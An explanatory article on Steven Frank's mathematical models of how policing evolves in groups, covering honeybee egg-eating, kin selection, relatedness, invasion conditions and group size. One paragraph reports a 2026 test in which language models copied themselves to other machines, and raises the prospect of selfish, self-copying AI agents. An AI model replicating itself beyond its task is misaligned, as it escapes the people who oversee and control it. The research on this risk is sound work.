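# When policing evolves in biological groups: repression-of-competition models and what they say about self-copying AI agents

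## Competition inside groups and the puzzle of policing

In evolutionary biology, policing is any trait by which members of a group, at some cost to themselves, suppress the competitive behaviour of other members. Honeybees are the standard example. A worker honeybee cannot mate, but she has working ovaries and can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers usually eat these eggs. In experiments that Ratnieks and Visscher described in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), workers discriminated strongly against male eggs laid by other workers.

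Honey bee workers regularly lay male eggs, but other workers eat most of them. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, used an enzyme to tell workers' eggs from the queen's in hives of 30,000 to 40,000 workers. A new egg contains only its mother's form of the enzyme, and Visscher chose hives where the queen's form differed from that of most of her daughters. Of 413 male eggs collected within two hours, eight could not have come from the queen. Of 1,549 left in the hive overnight, only four could not. Visscher also placed worker-laid eggs in two of the hives and counted them every 15 minutes. They vanished at a rate that would remove half in under half an hour. From these figures, he estimated that workers lay about 7% of a hive's male eggs, while only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. The 7% is extrapolated from twelve eggs, and anything from about 4%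 to 14% would fit the data. Even 4% would be far larger than workers' share of adult males.

A worker who searches the comb for other workers' eggs and eats them spends time and energy, but the whole hive gets the benefit. Because the queen mates with ten to twenty males, a worker on average shares more genes with the queen's sons than with other workers' sons, so it is in her genetic interest for the hive to raise the queen's. The same is true of workers who leave the searching to others. If these free riders get the same benefit without spending the time and energy, natural selection ought to favour them, and policing ought to disappear.

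Other groups face the same difficulty, but policing brings them a different benefit. Steven Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, distinguishes policing that shifts reproduction from one class of members to another, as in the honeybee, from policing that stops members from damaging a resource the group depends on. Egg-eating does not by itself make a hive more productive, but restraining the heaviest grazers on an overgrazed pasture leaves more grass for all. Frank's models deal mainly with cases like the pasture.

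### Selection, relatedness and restraint

Fitness is an individual's success in passing its genes to later generations, which in simple cases is its number of offspring. An animal in a group can raise its fitness by taking a larger share of what the group has, or by helping the group to have more. Within-group selection consists of differences in success among members of one group, and between-group selection consists of differences in success among whole groups. The two often favour opposite behaviour. An animal that overgrazes eats better than its neighbours, so within-group selection favours it, but a group full of such animals ruins its pasture and leaves fewer offspring than a group of moderate ones. In this literature, competitiveness is how much a member invests in taking a larger share, and it reduces group productivity, which is the total that the group has to share out, or its output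 of offspring.

Biologists argued for decades over whether to explain cooperation by selection between groups or by kin selection, in which a trait spreads because it helps relatives who carry the same genes. According to *Price's equation made clear* (2020), these are two ways of describing one process, and the dispute largely lacked substance. Frank frames his models in terms of kin selection, but they can be read either way, because groups whose members resemble one another also differ from other groups.

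Relatedness measures that resemblance. Frank defines it as the slope of a line on a graph, rather than as the family-tree fraction most people learn at school. Each animal in the population is a dot, placed horizontally by its own competitiveness and vertically by the average competitiveness of its group, including itself. The slope of the best-fit line through the dots is how much the group average rises, on average, for each unit increase in a member's own competitiveness.

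Suppose that groups have five members and that one member's competitiveness is 10 points above the population average. If the other four are strangers drawn at random, their expected competitiveness is the population average, so the group's average rises by 2. The slope is 2 in 10, which gives a relatedness of 0.2. If the other four are identical copies, the group's average rises by the full 10 and relatedness is 1. If they are partly similar and 5 points above the population average, the group's average rises by 6 and relatedness is 0.6. Because each animal counts as part of its own group, relatedness among strangers is one divided by the number of members rather than zero, which can be sizeable in a small group.

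High relatedness can limit competition within a group without any policing. When companions are close kin, a competitive animal harms others that carry the same genes, including the genes that made it competitive, so selection favours moderation. This self-restraint is easy to confuse with the good behaviour that policing produces. *When Resistance Is Useless* (2004), a study of ants, bees and wasps, uses the word "acquiescence" for workers that give up laying because other workers would destroy their eggs anyway. An acquiescent worker and a self-restrained one look alike, but only the acquiescent one would start laying if the policing stopped.

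Repression of competition includes policing and any other mechanism that leaves members little to gain at their neighbours' expense, such as a lottery that decides who reproduces. Frank argues that once members no longer benefit from competing within the group, they can do better only by making the whole group do better.

That explains why policing is useful to a group that has it, but not how it starts. To explain how it starts, theorists look for the invasion condition, the condition under which a rare new trait increases in a population that lacks it. Policing has difficulty meeting this condition because the first animal to police bears the full burden alone. A trait that would benefit everyone once it was common can still fail at this stage.

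### Why new kinds of individual need internal peace

Several times in the history of life, units that once reproduced on their own have joined into a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Separate genes formed genomes, single cells formed bodies, and solitary insects formed colonies. Biologists call such an event a major evolutionary transition, after John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry's 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*.

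Each transition gives cheats an opportunity to spread. *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (Frank, 1995) begins with the earliest cells, which must have held collections of small molecules that copied themselves. Accurate copying needed many of them to contribute. A molecule that used the shared machinery but contributed nothing would have copied itself faster than its neighbours and filled the cell, and the cell would have stopped working. The puzzle at the origin of life is therefore why such parasites did not take over.

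Cells that gather into a body face a similar problem, which biologists can observe in some living species. The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* feeds as single cells. Later, around a hundred thousand of them gather into a slug, which crawls for a while and then turns into a stalk topped with spores. Only the spores reproduce. Several research groups have found strains that cheat by ending up among the spores more often than expected from their share of the cells, which leaves other strains to build the stalk. In a honeybee colony, an egg laid by a worker is the equivalent of a cheating spore.

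A larger unit can hold together if its parts are related closely enough to restrain themselves, or if something represses the competition among them. Throughout the subject's history, researchers have asked which of these matters more.

### From fair meiosis to Frank's model

Frank sees Adam Smith as a forerunner, because Smith thought that people with enough common interest in their group would combine against members who harmed it. In biology the idea begins with Egbert Leigh, who applied it to genes in 1971 and 1977. Most animals carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, normally gives each copy an equal chance of getting into any one egg or sperm cell. Some chromosomes beat these odds, which is called meiotic drive, and as they spread they often carry harmful genes with them. Other genes in the body are then inherited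 alongside harmful genes more often. A mutation that suppresses the drive immediately avoids this association, so selection favours it. Leigh's metaphor for the result was a parliament of genes that stops a few members from profiting at the expense of the rest. The image comes from his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*, according to a University of Oxford page on more recent modelling. Frank warns that talk of "interests" can mislead here, because the suppressor spreads through its immediate advantage, not because genes act for the future good of the genome.

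For some years meiosis was the only convincing example, and the principle drew little notice. Richard Alexander, a zoologist at the University of Michigan, supplied another in books published in 1979 and 1987. He argued that human groups had long competed fiercely with one another, and that the winners were those whose laws limited "the reproductive strivings of individuals and subgroups within societies". One of his examples was monogamy, which evens out the chances of reproducing among young men, who are a society's most quarrelsome members and also its warriors. This is a conjecture about the deep past, and other explanations of monogamy are possible. Frank (2013), in *A new theory of cooperation*, remembers being "stunned" by the 1987 book because he had thought the theory of social evolution was complete.

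Meanwhile, other biologists were reaching similar ideas. In 1988 Francis Ratnieks worked out when worker insects should police each other, which depends on how many males the queen mates with. Christopher Starr and the team of Michał Woyciechowski and Adam Łomnicki had also taken up the question. Leo Buss's 1987 book *The Evolution of Individuality* treated the animal body as a society of competing cell lineages. Buss proposed that animals that set aside their future eggs and sperm early in development keep other cell lineages from competing to produce them. Maynard Smith replied in 1988 that growth from a single cell makes the cells of a body nearly identical genetically, so self-restraint would be enough. He also drew from the exchange a rule for every transition, that a higher unit can form only if "the disruptive effects of selection at the lower level be suppressed".

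Nobody had yet supplied a simple general model of how the suppression could evolve. Frank explained how he came to write one in an interview for Reflections on Papers Past's *Revisiting Frank 1995* (2019). In the 1980s, he recalled, biologists knew well that kin selection could explain cooperation in groups of near-clones, and that some highly cooperative groups were genetically mixed, but very few saw how deep a problem the mixed groups posed. Frank had finished his work on kin selection by 1987, had moved on to the genetics of hosts and parasites, and thought he would never again do significant new work on social evolution.

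Frank returned to the problem of competition within groups through research on parasites. Roy Anderson and Robert May had asked why some parasites harm their hosts badly and others hardly at all. Frank noticed that the parasites inside one host are a group living on a shared resource. A parasite that takes more than its neighbours may outgrow them while it ruins the host they all depend on. He began to model the simplest possible group, a set of replicating molecules in a primitive cell. His first model, published in 1994, had one trait, competitiveness, which only kin selection restrained. Restraint weakened steadily as relatedness fell, so the model did not explain restraint in groups whose members were not closely related.

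The 1995 article added a second trait, investment in repressing competition by others. A member could now compete hard and also put resources into limiting competition, and selection acted on both traits together. Among close kin, self-restraint was enough. As relatedness dropped, selection began to favour members who policed. Frank concluded that self-restraint "is not sufficient" and that increasing social complexity requires mutual policing. That conclusion is stronger than the simple model alone can support. The model shows that policing can limit competition where kinship fails, but some other mechanism may have done so in a given case.

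In an interview with Reflections on Papers Past twenty-two years later, Frank said this was the first mathematical model to show how unity can evolve despite limited relatedness, and still the simplest. He also said he had not followed the literature since 2003. Ratnieks had published a mathematical treatment of policing in insects before Frank's model, so the claim is easier to accept for the general case of any replicators that share a resource in a group than for policing specifically.

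In 2026 evolutionary biologists began to ask similar questions about artificial intelligence. Szathmáry, with Viktor Müller and Luc Steels, warned that AI systems able to copy themselves with variation could evolve by natural selection, which tends to produce "selfish" actors, and could bring about a new major transition. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describes their warning. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that they overstated how close this was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that current systems can already replicate. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), supports that claim with a test in which models copied themselves to other machines when instructed to, and some of the copies made further copies. Copying on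 instruction is still far from Darwinian evolution. But if such agents came to vary and to draw on the same limited computing power, some could gain at the expense of others. It would then matter whether agents that restrain their neighbours, at some disadvantage to themselves, could spread.

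## Frank's model: when paying to police neighbours is favoured

### Competition without policing

Frank's 1995 model adds policing to a simpler model in which members only compete. The simpler model describes the tragedy of the commons, as in an overgrazed pasture. According to *Natural selection at multiple scales* (2024), whether greedy or prudent users prevail depends on how strong competition is within groups compared with competition between them.

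Frank's model expresses both kinds of competition in one line. Write z for a member's competitiveness and z̄ for the average competitiveness of its group, counting the member itself. The member's fitness, w, is

w = (z/z̄)(1 − z̄)

The ratio z/z̄ is the member's share of the group's resources relative to an equal share. A member that competes as hard as its group's average has a ratio of 1 and gets an equal share. The term 1 − z̄ is group productivity per member. It is 1 in a group with no competition and falls linearly as average competitiveness rises.

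Even in a very peaceful group, a competitive member's gain is limited, because the member's own competitiveness z is part of the average z̄ that the equation divides by. If one member of a group of five competes and the other four do not, z̄ is a fifth of z, so the ratio z/z̄ is 5 and the competitor takes everything. *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary* (Frank, 1996) gives the general upper limit on the ratio as 1/r, where r is relatedness.

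Suppose that groups consist of five strangers, so that relatedness is 0.2, and that everyone has a competitiveness of 0.1. Productivity and everyone's fitness are both 0.9. If one member raises its competitiveness to 0.2, its group's average rises to 0.12 and productivity falls to 0.88. That member takes 1.67 times an equal share, and its fitness rises to about 1.47. The fitness of the other four falls to about 0.73. Selection favours the more competitive member, even though everyone would be worse off if the whole population competed harder.

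The advantage of competing harder shrinks as competitiveness spreads. Eventually the population reaches a level, written z*, at which a member that competes slightly more or slightly less than the rest has lower fitness. Theorists find z* by calculating how fast fitness changes as one member's z changes and looking for the point where that rate is zero.

In this calculation, z̄ changes along with z, because the member is part of its own group and its relatives tend to behave as it does. Frank replaced the rate at which z̄ changes with z by relatedness, r, which is defined as that slope. Taylor and Frank (1996), in *How to Make a Kin Selection Model*, justified this step by imagining a mutation that alters one copy of a gene and all the copies that relatives inherited from the same ancestor. Neighbours that carry the altered gene change their behaviour too, so the group's average moves by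 r, on average, for each unit of change in the individual. According to the interview with Reflections on Papers Past, Frank had relied on this shortcut privately for years and used it in the 1995 article before he and Peter Taylor had published it.

A small increase in z changes fitness in two ways:

- The member's share rises at the rate 1/z because the member competes harder, and falls at the rate r/z because its group's average has risen too. The net rate is (1 − r)/z. The share is a share of productivity, 1 − z, so this is worth (1 − r)(1 − z)/z.
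- Group productivity falls at the rate r. The member holds one equal share of it, so it loses r.

At z* the gain equals the loss, so (1 − r)(1 − z*)/z* = r. Multiplying both sides by z* gives (1 − r) − (1 − r)z* = rz*, and therefore

z* = 1 − r

Everyone then has the same competitiveness and an equal share, so fitness is equal to productivity, 1 − z*, which equals r. Clones have a relatedness of 1, so they do not compete and have a fitness of 1. Groups of five strangers settle at a competitiveness of 0.8 and a fitness of 0.2, a fifth of what they could have had if none of them competed. No member can then raise its fitness by competing more or less. Its fitness would fall to about 0.198 if it raised its competitiveness to 0.9, and to about 0.197 if it lowered it to 0.7.

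Fitness at this equilibrium equals r however destructive competition is. Taylor and Frank let productivity fall k times as fast as competitiveness rises, so that it is 1 − kz̄. Equilibrium competitiveness is then (1 − r)/k, so doubling the damage from competition halves competitiveness and leaves productivity at r.

Frank (1998), in *Foundations of Social Evolution*, connects the result to Hamilton's rule, the principle that a cooperative trait spreads when relatedness times its benefit exceeds its cost. Here the trait is restraint. A member that competes a little less loses (1 − z)/z per unit of restraint, because its share shrinks. If its whole group competed a little less, each member would gain 1/z per unit, because its rivals would take less and the resource would yield more. Restraint therefore spreads when r/z is greater than (1 − z)/z, that is, when z is above 1 − r.

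The same equation fits the parasites in a shared host that led Frank to the problem. In the interview, he also pointed out that it exactly matches an older theory of sex ratios, in which a mother who invests in sons that compete with neighbours' sons has less to invest in daughters. Frank (2009), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion*, treats r as the correlation between a member's behaviour and its group's, which need not come from genes. Individuals might choose companions who behave as they do, or an outside force might make them alike. When r is low, the model predicts severe competition, which is the problem Frank added policing to solve.

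### Adding policing

In the 1995 model each member has a second trait, its policing effort a, which runs from 0 to 1. The group's average effort, ā, is also the proportion of competition that the group suppresses. Frank's equation becomes

w = [ā − ca + (1 − ā)z/z̄][1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

The first bracketed term is the member's share. Policing protects a proportion ā of the resources, which members divide equally, so each gets ā from that part. Members compete for the rest, 1 − ā, and each gets z/z̄ times an equal share of it. The member also loses c for each unit of its own policing effort. The second bracketed term is group productivity. It has the same form as before, except that only the unsuppressed part of competitiveness, (1 − ā)z̄, does damage. The damage Frank had in mind was members destroying one another's offspring, such as eggs, or overusing the resource they all live on.

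If the five strangers, at their equilibrium competitiveness of 0.8, each put an effort of 0.5 into policing, and each unit of effort reduces a member's share by 0.1, everyone's share is 0.95. Productivity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.6, so fitness is 0.57, compared with 0.2 without policing. The first member to police gains much less, because it polices alone.

### When a rare policing mutant spreads

The derivation of the invasion condition starts with a population that has no policing, where competitiveness has settled at 1 − r and everyone's fitness is r. A rare mutant then appears that puts a small effort, δ, into policing and competes as hard as everyone else.

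The average policing effort in the mutant's group is rδ, because relatedness is the slope of the group's average on the individual's trait. The mutant's share is rδ − cδ + (1 − rδ), which simplifies to 1 − cδ. Since the mutant is neither more nor less competitive than its neighbours, it gets an equal share of both the protected and the contested resources, and it is worse off than they are only by the cost of policing. Productivity in its group is 1 − (1 − rδ)(1 − r). The mutant's fitness is therefore

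(1 − cδ)[1 − (1 − rδ)(1 − r)]

This is the form that Frank published in 1996, after letters about the 1995 article showed that readers had found the argument confusing. Multiplying out the square brackets gives r + rδ(1 − r), so the mutant's fitness can also be written as

r(1 − cδ)[1 + δ(1 − r)]

The rest of the population has a fitness of r, so the mutant spreads if (1 − cδ)[1 + δ(1 − r)] is greater than 1. For a very small effort, the product of the two small terms is negligible, and the condition becomes δ(1 − r) > cδ. Dividing by δ gives 1 − r > c, or

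r < 1 − c

Policing raises the productivity of the mutant's group by the proportion δ(1 − r) and reduces the mutant's own share by the proportion cδ. The benefit depends on 1 − r, which is how competitive the population already is. Close relatives restrain themselves, so a policing mutant among them has little competition left to suppress but still loses part of its share. Among distant relatives, competition is severe and productivity is low, so suppressing a small part of the competition is a large proportional improvement.

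Low relatedness also disadvantages the mutant. Fewer of its neighbours share its policing trait, so the group's average effort is only rδ and the absolute gain in productivity is small. But fitness in the population is also r, so the gain is large compared with what members already have, and the two effects of r cancel out.

Two cases show the difference. In both, the cost of policing is 0.1 per unit of effort and the mutant's effort is 0.1, so the mutant loses 1% of its share by policing.

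With a relatedness of 0.1, the population has a competitiveness of 0.9 and a fitness of 0.100. The mutant's policing raises its group's productivity by 9%, from 0.100 to 0.109. Policing also reduces the mutant's own fitness by 1%, to about 0.108. This is still higher than the population's 0.100, so policing spreads.

With a relatedness of 0.95, competitiveness is only 0.05 and fitness is 0.950. Policing can raise productivity by only 0.5%, to about 0.955. The policing mutant also loses 1% of its fitness, which leaves it at about 0.945, so policing dies out.

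The low-relatedness case also helps explain how policing can spread despite free riders. A group of ten strangers has a relatedness of 0.1. If one mutant member polices, the nine free riders each have a fitness of 0.109, while the mutant has 0.108. But the mutant is rare, and nearly all the members who do not police live in groups without any policing, where fitness is 0.100, so policing still increases in the population as a whole.

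The condition r < 1 − c holds only for mutants that police a little. For a mutant with policing effort δ, the exact condition is r < 1 − c/(1 − cδ), which is stricter. Frank plotted the extreme case, in which the mutant puts its full effort into policing at once (δ = 1). With a cost of 0.25, mutants that police a little can spread at any relatedness below 0.75, but a full-effort mutant can spread only below about 0.67. If the cost is 0.5 or more, a full-effort mutant cannot spread at any relatedness, so policing can evolve only by small steps.

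### Two end states

The invasion condition determines only whether policing starts. Finding the level it reaches requires following policing and competitiveness together, because competitiveness changes as policing spreads. The same method gives the rate at which fitness changes with each trait when everyone in the population is nearly alike.

For competitiveness, the rate is

(1 − a){(1 − r)[1 − (1 − a)z]/z − r(1 − ca)}

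Setting the part in curly brackets to zero gives the competitiveness that selection favours at any level of policing:

z = (1 − r)/{1 − a[1 − r(1 − c)]}

Without policing this is 1 − r, as before. For policing effort, the rate is

rz(1 − ca) − c[1 − (1 − a)z]

The positive term is the benefit of suppressing more competition, and the negative term is the cost. If competitiveness keeps pace with policing, we can substitute the value of z above into this expression. Every factor in the result is positive except possibly 1 − r − c, so policing increases exactly when r < 1 − c, whatever its current level. Policing therefore either never starts or rises to its maximum of 1, where the group suppresses all competition.

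Without policing, average fitness is r. With full policing, productivity is 1 and everyone bears the full cost c, so average fitness is 1 − c. Selection takes the population to whichever state has the higher average fitness. The table shows both outcomes for c = 0.1.

| Relatedness | Competitiveness without policing | Fitness without policing | Fitness of a rare mutant with effort 0.1 | End state | Competitiveness in the end state | Fitness in the end state |
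|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.108 | full policing | 10 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.520 | full policing | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.800 | 0.808 | full policing | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.945 | no policing | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With full policing, groups of near-strangers do exactly as well as groups of close kin. Frank therefore claims that policing can unite a group even when its members are not closely related.

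Average fitness can fall for a time while policing spreads. With a relatedness of 0.5 and a cost of 0.4, policing spreads because 0.5 is less than 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. Average fitness starts at 0.50, drops to about 0.49 when policing effort is around a third, and ends at 0.60. It drops because policing lowers the fitness of the members who do it, and the competitiveness that rises alongside policing offsets much of the benefit. Policing still spreads because selection favours members that do better than others alive at the same time, even if they do worse than their ancestors did.

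### Why competitiveness rises under policing

In Frank's model, policing makes members more competitive, even though it makes competition less rewarding. In the equation for competitiveness, policing reduces the extra share that a member can win by competing harder, but it reduces the damage from competing harder in the same proportion. It also makes the group more productive, so each extra bit of share is worth more. Frank's own explanation is that a proportion a of a member's investment in competition goes into avoiding the police, and members invest more to make up for it. The model also leaves out any direct fitness loss from competing, which would limit competitiveness. Frank added one in 1996, and with it competitiveness can fall again when policing is strong.

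With a relatedness and a cost of 0.1, competitiveness rises from 0.9 without policing to 1.65 when the group suppresses half of all competition, and to about 5 when it suppresses 90%. The competition that members actually express, (1 − a)z, falls much more slowly than policing rises. It is still 0.83 at half policing and 0.50 at 90%. As policing approaches 1, competitiveness approaches

(1 − r)/[r(1 − c)]

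which is 10 in this example. Full policing also needs competitiveness to stay above a certain minimum. When policing is complete, the rate for policing effort becomes rz(1 − c) − c, which is positive only if z is greater than c/[r(1 − c)]. That expression is therefore the lowest competitiveness at which full policing can maintain itself. If members were less competitive than that, suppressing competition would not be worth the cost, and members who policed slightly less would do better. In the example the minimum is 1.11, far below the 10 that selection produces. In general, competitiveness ends up above the minimum exactly when 1 − r is greater than c, which is the invasion condition again.

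Competitiveness above 1 can evolve under strict policing, but it would make productivity negative without policing. Frank compared members this competitive to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure balances the pressure of the water and makes it explode if brought to the surface. Similarly, members that evolved under strict policing would cause chaos in a group without it. If the comparison holds for real groups, a group that loses its policing is worse off than one that never had any, because its members have evolved to compete harder. The equation cannot be used to calculate how much worse, since a negative fitness has no meaning.

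### The double standard

In an interview with Reflections on Papers Past, Frank noted that a member can invest significantly in competing within its group and, at the same time, in repressing competition. The two traits do not conflict in his model. A member gains by reducing competition in its group, because the group then produces more, and it also gains by taking a larger share of whatever remains open to competition. Selection acts on both traits in each member, and a member with a strong tendency to compete benefits as much from policing as any other.

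A different kind of model supports this point. Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, tracked the genes for both traits across generations, whereas Frank modelled the traits directly. They found that selection did not create any association between the two sets of genes. Highly competitive types were as likely to be police as "civilians", their word for members who do not police.

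A member's support for enforcement is therefore no evidence that it would behave well without enforcement. Frank also argues in his 2009 chapter that policing gives group members similar payoffs however much each invests in selfish behaviour, so it has some of the same effect as relatedness without making the members themselves alike.

### What the model claims and what it assumes

If the model's assumptions hold, it follows logically that policing spreads when r is below 1 − c. Observations can therefore show only whether a particular species meets the assumptions, which limits what the model can establish about any real group. An ant colony that polices for some other reason neither supports nor refutes the model. In *Foundations of Social Evolution*, Frank suggested a more testable use for such theories. They are weak at predicting how a trait will look in one species, but they may predict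 which of two populations that differ in a single factor, such as relatedness, will have more of the trait.

The results depend on the following assumptions:

- Mutations have small effects and members of the population differ little. This is what justifies replacing the slope with r, as Taylor and Frank explain, and it is why the invasion condition is so simple.
- Fitness changes smoothly with each trait. Schonmann, Boyd and Vicente (2012) point out that the method requires a fitness function that has a slope everywhere, and that some important cases lack one, including some data on microbes and repeated games with many players. Frank's own equation is smooth, but a group in which policing worked only above some threshold might not be.
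- The genes for competing and for policing vary independently of each other. Frank said in the 2003 review that this is a good approximation when mutations are small and do not affect both traits at once.
- One value of relatedness applies to both traits, and it stays the same as they evolve.
- All members are equally strong, and policing costs each of them the same amount per unit of effort.
- The cost of policing is a fraction of what a member gets, so policing is cheap in absolute terms when the group is poor. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, drew attention to this assumption, which matters most in the groups where the model predicts that policing spreads most easily.
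- Policing is fully effective and makes no mistakes. A group that puts in an average effort of 0.5 suppresses exactly half of all competition, and a group with full policing loses nothing to competition.
- Productivity falls in a straight line as expressed competition rises.
- Competing costs a member nothing except through its effect on the group.
- More productive groups leave proportionally more descendants in the population as a whole. Their offspring do not mainly compete with one another.

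Unlike some other theories of cooperation, the model does not require members to recognise one another, remember past behaviour or expect to meet again. Frank considered this an advantage over explanations based on reciprocity, in which individuals cooperate with those who have cooperated with them, because his model can apply to molecules and cells as well as to animals.

Brandvain and Wade tested how far the results depend on Frank's method. In their models, each trait depends on one gene with two versions. Young animals compete and police only among their siblings, then leave, mix with the rest of the population and mate at random. Without policing, competitiveness settled at 1/2 among full siblings, whose relatedness is 1/2, and at 3/4 among half siblings, whose relatedness is 1/4. Policing could spread from rarity when its cost was below 1/2 among full siblings and below 3/4 among half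 siblings. These results, and the level of competitiveness under full policing, agree with Frank's simpler calculation.

Brandvain and Wade differ from Frank on what happens before a population reaches the end state. For many combinations of gene effects, they found stable mixtures, in which police live alongside civilians or strong competitors alongside weak ones. A new mutation can break up such a mixture and bring the population closer to Frank's end state, but the right mutations have to arise in the right order. They estimated that this takes roughly one divided by the square of the mutation rate, in generations. If one gene copy in 100,000 mutates in each generation, that is around ten billion generations. They concluded that few species last long enough to be sure of reaching the end state. The all-or-nothing outcome of Frank's model is therefore a better guide to the direction of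 selection than to what biologists should expect to find, and a real population in which only some members police does not contradict the model.

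## Relatedness and group size: why policing can be strongest among distant kin

Frank's condition for policing to start, r < 1 − c, does not include group size, so the same condition applies to five animals or five thousand with the same relatedness. Group size still matters because it helps determine relatedness.

### How group size sets relatedness

In a group of N unrelated members, relatedness is 1/N because each member counts as part of its own group. In his 2003 review, Frank described this number as the chance of picking the same animal twice in two random draws from the group.

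Members may also resemble one another because they are kin. Write r* for the relatedness between two different members. A random draw from the group picks the member itself with probability 1/N, and the resemblance is then complete. Otherwise it picks someone else, and the resemblance is r*. Averaging the two gives

r = 1/N + (1 − 1/N)r*

*Ecology and multilevel selection explain aggression in spider colonies* (Biernaskie and Foster, 2016) uses this form. Frank (1996) used a shorter one, r = 1/N + r*, which is close when N is large or r* is small but gives clones a relatedness above 1.

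The table shows r for three group sizes.

| Group size | Strangers (r* = 0) | Half siblings (r* = 0.25) | Full siblings (r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.288 | 0.525 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.258 | 0.505 |

Subtracting any of these numbers from 1 gives the competitiveness that evolves without policing, and also the highest cost at which policing can start. Among strangers, this maximum cost rises from 0.80 in groups of five to 0.99 in groups of 100, while fitness without policing falls from 0.20 to 0.01. Among full siblings, the maximum rises only from 0.40 to about 0.50. Group size matters little among kin because r cannot fall below r*.

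Frank argued that it makes no sense to consider r = 0 when groups are small compared with the population. This fits the equations, in which r = 0 would make competitiveness 1 and productivity zero, so nobody would leave offspring.

The 1/N part of r is the benefit a member gives itself. A policing member among strangers has no kin to help, but it still benefits from improving its own group. Pepper's *Relatedness in Trait Group Models of Social Evolution* distinguishes "whole-group" traits, which affect every member including the trait's bearer, from "other-only" traits, which affect only the bearer's companions. Policing in Frank's model is a whole-group trait. If it helped only companions, the 1/N would drop out, and even slightly costly policing could not spread among strangers.

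The condition for policing to start is the same whether the damage from competition depends on the group's average competitiveness or on its total. Frank's equation uses the average. Biernaskie and Foster also modelled groups in which the total matters, for example because every greedy member depletes the same scarce food. If productivity falls at a rate b, competitiveness settles at (N − 1)(1 − r*)/(bN) when the average matters and at (N − 1)(1 − r*)/(bN²) when the total matters. For strangers with b = 1, going from five members to 100 raises competitiveness from 0.80 to 0.99 in the first case and lowers it from 0.16 to about 0.01 in the second, but productivity ends up at 1/N in both. Members of a large group compete less when the total matters, but each unit of competition does N times as much harm, so policing that suppresses a given proportion of competition gives the same benefit in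 both cases.

The table varies group size and kinship separately, but in nature the two are linked. *The evolution of group size and kin structure in complex societies* (Shen, Rubenstein and Liu, 2026) models groups of up to nine animals in which births, deaths and the arrival of outsiders determine both group size and kinship. When existing members control who joins, they admit unrelated outsiders mainly while the group is small and unproductive, so average kinship is higher in larger groups. When outsiders can force their way in, groups grow larger and kinship stays low. The model doesn't include policing, but it implies that biologists cannot infer relatedness from group size alone.

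### Why close kin do not police more

Under Frank's condition, selection favours policing more strongly among distant kin than among close kin. The biologist David Queller, whom Brandvain and Wade quote, called this pattern "contrary to simple expectation" in 2006. One would expect the reverse because policing lowers the fitness of the member that does it and benefits the whole group, and kin selection generally favours such traits more strongly when the beneficiaries are close relatives.

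Brandvain and Wade resolved the puzzle by comparing families of full siblings with families of half siblings, who share only a mother. They split the change in a policing gene's frequency into a part within families and a part between families. If policing reduces an individual's reproduction, policing genes always become less common within a family, because police leave fewer offspring than their non-policing siblings. Selection between families favors these genes if competition is severe enough for the benefits of policing to outweigh this loss.

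Close kinship helps policing through selection both between and within families. Half of the genetic variation in policing lies between families of full siblings, but only a quarter lies between families of half siblings. These fractions equal r, and in groups of N strangers the fraction is 1/N. Selection between families therefore has twice as much variation to act on among full siblings, and Brandvain and Wade found that it favours policing about twice as strongly there. Selection within families acts on the remaining variation, which is half among full siblings and three quarters among half siblings, so it also works less strongly against policing genes among full siblings while policing is still rare.

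All of this assumes that the two kinds of family compete equally hard. If competitiveness stays at some value z, a rare gene for a little policing spreads when

c < rz/(1 − z)

At the same level of competitiveness, z, the limit on cost is half as high for half siblings, z/(4 − 4z), as for full siblings, z/(2 − 2z). But without policing, competitiveness evolves to 1/2 among full siblings and 3/4 among half siblings. Putting these levels into the formulas gives limits of 1/2 and 3/4, which are Brandvain and Wade's thresholds. The table shows what happens to a policing gene with a cost of 0.6.

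| | Full siblings | Half siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cost at which policing can start, if competitiveness is 0.7 in both | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| Result for a cost of 0.6 | policing spreads | policing dies out |
| Competitiveness that evolves without policing | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Highest cost at which policing can start, after competitiveness has evolved | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Result for a cost of 0.6 | policing dies out | policing spreads |

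The general formula shows why the result reverses. Its numerator contains r, the effect of kinship, and its denominator is 1 − z, productivity without policing. Once competitiveness has evolved, r equals 1 − z and the two cancel, as in Frank's derivation, which leaves z as the limit on cost. Kinship then affects that limit only by having already reduced competition.

The same cancellation applies to group size. If one member of a group of five strangers puts an effort of 0.1 into policing, the group's average effort rises by 0.02 and productivity rises 8%, from 0.200 to 0.216. In a group of 100 strangers, average effort rises by only 0.001 and productivity rises 9.9%, from 0.0100 to about 0.0110. The absolute gain is a sixteenth as large, but the proportional gain is larger. Policing looks better in the larger group only because Frank counts its cost as a proportion of what a member gets,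 an assumption that El Mouden and colleagues relaxed.

Brandvain and Wade's thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4 hold for large families. In their model, every family has exactly the mix of genes that its parents would produce on average, but a small family can differ from that mix by chance. By the formula for r, five full siblings have a relatedness of 0.6, so policing could start only if its cost were below 0.4.

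### Is policing a form of kin selection?

Brandvain and Wade concluded that biologists had been wrong to treat policing as an alternative to kin selection. In their models, policing spreads the same way altruism does, when selection for it between groups outweighs selection against it within groups.

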